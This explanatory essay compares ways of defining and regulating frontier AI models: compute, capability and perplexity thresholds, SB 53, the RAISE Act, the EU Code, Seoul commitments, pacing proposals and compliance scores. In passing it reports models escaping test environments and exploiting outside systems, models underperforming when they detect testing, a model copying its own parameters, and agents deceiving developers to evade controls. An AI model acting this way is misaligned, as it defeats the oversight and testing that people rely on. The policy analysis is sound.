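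Much of the Beijing list concerns what a system is able to do, which is a much stricter test than what it does. According to the Governor of California's office, models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems in dozens of recent incidents. After those incidents, a developer would have trouble proving that its best model can't carry out a damaging cyberattack. At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists proposed that red lines should deal with behaviour, and that testers should consider both whether a system can do something and how inclined it is to do it. A model that is capable of a prohibited act but reliably refuses to do it might then comply. It would be hard to show that a model refuses reliably, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it.

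Testing for a red line requires replacing words like "substantially" and "unduly" with a measurement. For biological weapons, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, describes a threat simulation. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

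Suppose 100 novices work with the model and 100 without it, and that 20 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 20 percentage points. If the red line is an increase of 5 points, the trial can't establish which side of it the model is on, so the model fails if the developer must show that it is below the line and passes if a regulator must show that it is above. A red line therefore needs a number, a level of confidence and a rule about who has to prove what, and the last of these may matter most. It also matters how closely the simulated steps resemble a real attack, which testers can't check directly.

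### Computing thresholds

Threat simulations are slow and expensive, so lawmakers have looked for a simpler way to decide which models deserve the attention. The usual choice is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer used to train the model. A good approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

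Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is about this size. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and this model uses 3.6 times that amount. It is still below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition, and a draft federal bill would do the same.

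*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) sets out qualifications to these figures. A European developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The 10^26 figure dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached that level, and the article finds no strong technical basis for it.

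Computing thresholds are attractive because developers can tell roughly whether a model will exceed them before training begins, without interpreting the model's answers or recruiting novices to test it. Their weakness is that training FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, and the relationship between that and what the model can do keeps changing.

One reason is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computing, a trend that the research group Epoch AI tracks as "software efficiency". If the computing needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today would be just as dangerous but take only 4 × 10^25 next year, under California's threshold, and about 4 × 10^24 in three years, under the EU's.

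A model's design also affects its training compute. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for the smaller model above. Developers can also make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. This gives the small model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

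Running a model after training also takes computing power, about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve much harder problems, while its training total stays at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that regulation would become more diffuse and complex once developers could no longer rely only on scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It recommended more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks to regulate.

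In early December 2026 Anthropic released evidence against the current thresholds. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. California's SB 53 also counts this stage, so some of the most capable models in the world seem to fall outside its definition of a frontier model. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's lower threshold could still cover many of the models that SB 53 misses.

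backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion, that agreements which rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be too late, because unmonitored clusters could soon be big enough to train dangerous models. This goes further than the figures can support. Training a model is only part of the work, and a company also needs computing for the experiments that make such efficient training possible. But the disclosure does put pressure on anyone who wants a fixed threshold to say how often it should fall.

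The Center for Data Innovation worries more that a fixed compute threshold will burden ordinary models. It cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which would be unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold can do this and still miss dangerous models. The Center wants Congress to have a federal agency maintain a definition based on capabilities. The European Commission can already amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

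### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers that use this approach specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon. They then test each new model. If it crosses the threshold, they must take further measures, such as protecting it better against theft or delaying its release.

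Ideally, the duties would apply only to dangerous models, including those that were cheap to train. In practice, each developer still sets its own thresholds, and the tests have several problems.

Widely used tests of AI models soon stop distinguishing worrying models from ordinary ones, because most models come to score near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traced scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

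A low score on an easy test of dangerous capabilities is decent evidence that a model is harmless, but a high score shows only that the tester needs a harder test. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons-related capabilities, though it hadn't established this. A standard has to specify what developers must do when a capability is neither proven nor ruled out. Duties that begin only when someone proves the capability may begin late, but if they begin as soon as nobody can rule it out, they may soon apply to every new model.

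A test also shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Users will have more time and may find better prompts or tools. The model may detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. The developer has a reason to want a low score, and can get one without any dishonesty by putting little effort into the testing.

The other difficulty is that by the time testers find a dangerous capability, the model already exists, so someone could steal it or the developer could already be using it internally. The California recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. That would help, but it would not make the testing itself safe, as the escapes from test environments show.

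### Perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a measure that comes between computing and capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear in a passage, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

The part in brackets, with its minus sign, is the average negative log-probability, or loss. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.83. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

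On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its pretrained models' perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

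Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this a more general principle. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed people. They also wanted safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities increased. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh if the limit moves only after a developer has met a real test, but about right if developers decide for themselves whether they have met it. Pachocki's proposal did not name anyone else to decide.

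One advantage of perplexity over FLOP is that it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computing, so a developer can't get under the limit by training more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, calling perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

Mowshowitz also noticed something in OpenAI's data that counts against using perplexity alone. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had similar scores. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of it. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again, so a limit would have more effect now than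 it would have had then. (OpenAI concedes that it measured this on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact.)

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed collaboration on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: it misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

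For the first point he used OpenAI's models. Faisal reported these figures, in which capability is a score on Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text very well is bound to be fairly capable, but one that predicts it less well may have gained a lot of capability from later training.

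In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much this matters. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that they do. With pretraining capped, companies would presumably move people and computing into later training, which would make the slowdown smaller. Kaplan worries about this shift too, and thinks that heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models could be less safe.

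*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. The company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give probability zero to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test passage would make its perplexity infinite. The model would comply with any limit and be about as useful as before. A near-zero probability would also work. In the four-token passage above, lowering the last probability from 0.25 to one in a million raises the perplexity from 2.83 to about 63.

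An auditor would catch that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard even to classify. For instance, companies split text into tokens in different ways. The four-token passage had a total probability of 1/64. A model that gave it the same probability but split it into six tokens would have a perplexity of 2, because the sixth root of 64 is 2. Measuring by character instead of by token fixes this problem. It doesn't help when a company, perhaps for good reasons, switches to a different training objective or trains on unusual data that happen to worsen the model's predictions. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and sometimes to train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

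They still favour the proposal, at least if a reasonable third party does the judging. They think it is easier to check than a promise to write a good safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), and they expect an imperfect standard to improve as people find its flaws. They don't see comparing companies as a serious obstacle either, since an outsider could make one test passage for everybody. They worry more about overhang, which is progress that builds up unused. If a company discovered how to double its training efficiency while a cap was in force, it could use the whole improvement on the day the cap ended, or a rival could steal it. They would therefore like to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They think a cap would still be useful despite overhang, because the delay gives people more time and governments might lift the cap gradually or never.

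Kaplan would rather combine three measurements: the capability of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. These measurements relate more directly to the dangers that Anthropic and OpenAI say they fear, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would need the third. But a developer can lower a capability score too, by testing half-heartedly, so Kaplan's approach would depend on evaluators at least as much as Pachocki's would. Each company also has some reason to prefer a measure on which it would reach the limit last. Outsiders can't tell which company a perplexity cap would stop first, because the two measured perplexity on different text and in different units.

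### Choosing between the measures

| Basis for coverage | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Low until someone attaches a test and a number | Depends on the test; a plain ban on a use leaves less room for argument | Very close |
| Training computing | High, and known before training | Moderate; distillation and later computing get round it | Distant, and more so each year |
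| Capability test | Moderate; results need interpretation | Low if the developer runs the test, better with independent testers | Close for the abilities tested |
| Perplexity | High for one company on fixed text, lower between companies | Low without auditors who can see code and data | Indirect; it misses learning after pretraining |

The easiest measures to apply are mostly the least directly related to harm, so it makes sense to use different measures for different purposes. The amount of computing used to train a model is a tolerable basis for deciding which models to test, but a poor one for declaring a model safe. A mistake in choosing which models to test means some unnecessary testing or a missed model. Capability tests are better suited to deciding what a developer must do next, and a red line suits the few results after which no safeguard would be enough.

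If Anthropic's figures are typical, though, 10^26 FLOP is too high even for choosing which models to test. Drafters could lower it, which would bring in many harmless models, or they could decide coverage by company instead. California already uses revenue as well as FLOP. A rule covering every new model from developers above a certain revenue or research budget would apply however efficiently they trained it. Such a rule would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's, so the standard would still need a capability test for all developers.

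## What the standard requires of developers

Most of the safety duties that leading developers have today come from four texts. Companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing the Code is optional, but the EU's AI Act binds companies either way, and those that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show by other means that they comply with the Act. The other two texts are state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

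To see the differences, suppose an American company has signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code, earns well over $500 million a year, and sells in Europe, California and New York. Early in 2027 it starts training a model that will take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for both state laws to apply.

### Before release

Under the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, the company has to assess the model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The Code leads to a tighter schedule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which sketches a possible company plan under the Code, begins the assessment with pretraining. It calls for quick tests each time the effective compute doubles, so this model would get four on its way from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It also calls for tests after each later stage of training and before the company gives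 the model new tools or lets more teams use it, and for a full assessment before release. METR chose these trigger points as an illustration, and a company could justify others.

*California SB 53* (2025) has no such schedule. It requires the company to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, and a summary of its results by the time it deploys the model. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of the model, normally every three months. The internal-use summaries matter because a company may use a model internally long before selling it.

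The company also has to know which dangers to look for. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, compares the Code with SB 53. Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code adds harmful manipulation, while SB 53 adds serious crimes, such as extortion or theft, that an AI system commits on its own. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that could help criminals shut down one hospital might therefore concern regulators in Europe but not in California or New York. Both state laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", which probably exempts most military use. The Seoul commitments refer only to "severe risks", so each company draws up its own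 list.

The biggest disagreement is over who tests the model for dangerous capabilities. A company that has signed the Code must normally use independent evaluators as well as its own team. Kodama and Chen list what the evaluators may need: the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, a version with few guardrails, and enough time (at least twenty business days is recommended). The company doesn't need independent evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions another exception, for companies that can't find suitable experts.

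California and New York only require a company to publish how far outside evaluators were involved, and a company could lawfully report that it used none. CSIS found that California's lawmakers added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Illinois requires an independent audit every year, starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as a significant step beyond the other two. However, the auditors will check whether a company complies with the law rather than test its model.

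If the tests show that the model is dangerous, its parameters need protection, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The Seoul signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders. California and New York require the company to describe its security practices and then follow them. Only the Code specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop. At a minimum, these are outside attackers other than states, and insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its own parameters elsewhere. This minimum excludes foreign intelligence services, but the company must also consider any other attackers it expects. METR's example exempts models weaker than one that anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

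Developers also need safeguards against misuse. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, mentions filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and opening access in stages. METR's example shows how a company might link such measures to test results. One of its risk tiers begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. The company must also check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities before it releases the model.

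METR made up that tier, and developers are free to choose others. None of the four texts sets a result that every developer must achieve, as aviation's 90-second evacuation rule does for manufacturers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest, saying that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This lets the requirement rise as practice improves, without anybody having to amend the text. But the leading developers largely determine the state of the art, so if they all neglected some safeguard, this clause would do little to make them adopt it.

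### The promise to hold a model back

The company now has to decide whether to release the model. The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise on this point. Each signatory promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk that low, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

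The company defines the limit itself, and nobody else has to approve it. It should get input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and the limit should be consistent with any relevant international agreements that government has joined. The company must explain how it chose the limit and give examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the limit.

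Suppose the company will tolerate at most a 1% chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. It puts the chance at 3% without safeguards, and believes its safeguards would stop 80% of attempts. That leaves 0.6%, so it can release the model. If outside testers found that the safeguards stop only 60% of attempts, the remaining risk would be 1.2%, and the company would have to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. A rival with a limit of 2% could release an identical model with the same weak safeguards and still keep its promise. Estimates of such small probabilities are mostly guesswork, which is partly why companies tend to define thresholds by capabilities instead, though they still choose which capabilities to use.

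The Code has a similar structure. In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and then decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. The main difference is that signatories must send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, but it doesn't forbid any release. The company must also comply with its own published framework, and Kodama and Chen point out that its commitments are legally binding. If the framework repeats the Seoul promise, a company that breaks the promise also violates California law. The same is true in New York.

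This is a clever way to turn voluntary promises into law, but companies can weaken those promises. A company that expects to cross its own threshold can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they explain why. And since a company is liable only for what it has promised, it has a reason to promise less.

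### Incidents and publication

Incidents can happen before release as well as after it, as when models escaped from test environments in 2026. The Seoul commitments include no duty to report incidents. Under the Code, the company must notify the AI Office within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, or fifteen days of serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the problem.

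California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also starts the reporting period earlier, when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the company can't gain time by investigating slowly.

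The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it, because even a short deadline like New York's doesn't apply to events the law doesn't cover. If a thief copies a model's parameters and nobody is hurt, the Code requires a report within five days. The two state laws don't require one on that ground, because they cover a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. They probably also wouldn't cover an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which did little damage, unless the agents had deceived their own developer to get round its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

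Europe's rules also have gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the AI Act's duty to report incidents depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. As an example, it says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

Both state laws also require the company to publish a report by the day it releases a model. The report must give the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The company can remove trade secrets or security details if it explains the removal and keeps the full text for five years. New York's law requires the company's framework to describe its methods "in detail", a phrase California's law does not use, and New York's new AI office can issue rules requiring more. Under the Seoul commitments,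 companies also promise public transparency, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. The Code requires companies to give the regulator a full report and to publish summaries where necessary.

The table shows what the four texts have in common.

| Duty | Seoul | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and publish at least a summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in detail |
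| Assess severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set thresholds or limits for risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce the risks found | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect the model's parameters | Yes | Yes, against named kinds of attacker | Yes, by its own plan | Yes, by its own plan |
| Hold back a model whose risk is too high | Yes | Yes | Only if its own plan says so | Only if its own plan says so |
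| Report serious incidents | No | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Summarize internal-use risks for the state, normally every three months | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use independent evaluators | "As appropriate" | Yes, with exceptions | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used |
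| Report to a regulator before release | No | Yes | No | No |
| Assess harmful manipulation | Company's choice | Yes | No | No |
| File ownership details and pay towards the regulator's costs | No | No | No | Yes |

The top five rows are the actual minimum today: writing a plan, looking for severe risks, acting on them, protecting the parameters and informing the public. CSIS reached much the same list across its nine frameworks, and called the most accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" that everybody involved could agree to. A careful company would do all of this anyway. Only the Code contains in full the duties that would constrain a careless company, such as outside testing and a report to the regulator before release.

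Some stricter duties have disappeared. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 has since revived the idea as a voluntary promise.

### Five principles for a stricter law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would go well beyond the common minimum. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, set out its five principles:

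- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block releases, and also training and internal use.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
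- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
- Capability thresholds would block companies from training or deploying more powerful models unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Parts of this standard were already in a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that framework would have required a risk report every six months, incident reports within 15 days and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company. It proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to keep companies from picking lenient ones. It also would have given the government authority to block risky models. The November version focuses more on what happens inside a company before release and adds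 the two limits on speed.

The government's power to block a model would be the biggest change. In all four existing texts, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough. Under Amodei's second principle, the government could overrule the developer, even on a model meant only for the company's own use. That would remove the weakness in the Seoul promise, because a company could no longer release a dangerous model by setting itself a generous limit. It would also give officials a lot of power over a few companies. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but how much protection that gives would depend on the details.

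Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary restraint fails if even one company defects. Parekh reports that he also wants federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could keep stricter rules.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weak form of the speed limit. It starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt, and that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. For the law, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and would let a qualified agency increase it substantially.

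The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said the offer left him nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that nothing at all would happen during each 14-day wait. The six waits would then gain 84 days. He regards both assumptions as optimistic.

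The same arithmetic can be applied to the longer waits. It also gives the largest number of generations that could follow one another in a year, if each model had to wait before helping to build the next:

| Wait | Time gained over six generations, at most | Generations per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 |

The real gains would be smaller, because people and older models keep working during the wait. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Without any AI for 14 days, Anthropic would therefore lose about seven days of progress. It would lose less than seven days if it gave up only its newest model, as it would during the wait. The loss would approach 14 days only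 if the new model were vastly better at research than the one before it.

The rule is meant for that last case. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and that a waiting period could stop the process from accelerating out of control. A fixed wait is useful in this way because it hardly slows development when a generation takes six months but slows it a lot when a generation takes a week. But a two-week wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, which is extraordinarily fast progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lower the limit to four to six, which is slow enough for people to study one model before the next arrives.

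The main reason to start at 14 days is competition. According to Amodei, American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over China is seldom longer than six to twelve months. A company that waited 90 days on its own could lose its position within two model generations, whereas a 14-day wait would set it back little even if no other company followed. If a law made all the American companies wait, none would lose ground to another, but four waits of 90 days could use up most or all of their lead over China, so Amodei combines the speed limit with stronger export controls on chips.

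Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that, whatever its rivals do, and he wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Whether that would help depends on how much the danger falls when one developer drops out, which neither of them can measure. If the others are just as dangerous without Anthropic, stopping alone does little more than delay the danger until they catch up, though it might persuade some of them to stop too. Häggström's criticism is strongest where it doesn't depend on this question. Fourteen days is so short that fear of rivals can't fully explain why Anthropic didn't choose twenty or thirty.

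A short wait could still be a useful trial of the definitions that a longer wait would need. Somebody has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as an advance on its own. Somebody also has to separate research on capabilities from the exempt work on safety and security. For example, a model that finds bugs in the company's training software makes the software more secure and may also make it faster.

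## Whether voluntary promises have been kept

The easiest of the Seoul commitments to check is the promise to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024 and four joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to early June, found that Z.ai still had no published framework and urged Mistral to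 publish a full one.

Besides publishing a framework, the signatories promised to stop developing a model, or not release it, if they couldn't make its risk tolerable. METR found that nine frameworks set conditions for withholding release and eight for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks with both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic has since withdrawn its part of the promise. Cohere's framework had neither. METR's tally covers only the text of the frameworks. It credited xAI with conditions for halting a release, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

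### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

The most systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an older set of promises, the eight White House commitments of 2023. Sixteen companies made them (seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024). The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

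On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, and Apple came last with 4. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters from theft, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the company scores, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, which makes 8 out of 48. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest was 92%, for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half the companies made no models that generate these and mostly got full marks for having nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%.

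A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to say little about its security. But at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably have published more. Wang and colleagues also scored generously in places. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of a partnership with a child-safety organization, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

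The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company gets full credit for what it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each promise and whether it was new.

### Grades for current practice

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, measures companies against good practice as well as their own promises. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including the quality of each company's safety framework.

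| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

A developer can get a low grade without having broken a promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek published no framework, but they never signed the Seoul commitments. The reviewers' criticisms of the better frameworks are more relevant to whether promises have been kept. Some of these frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

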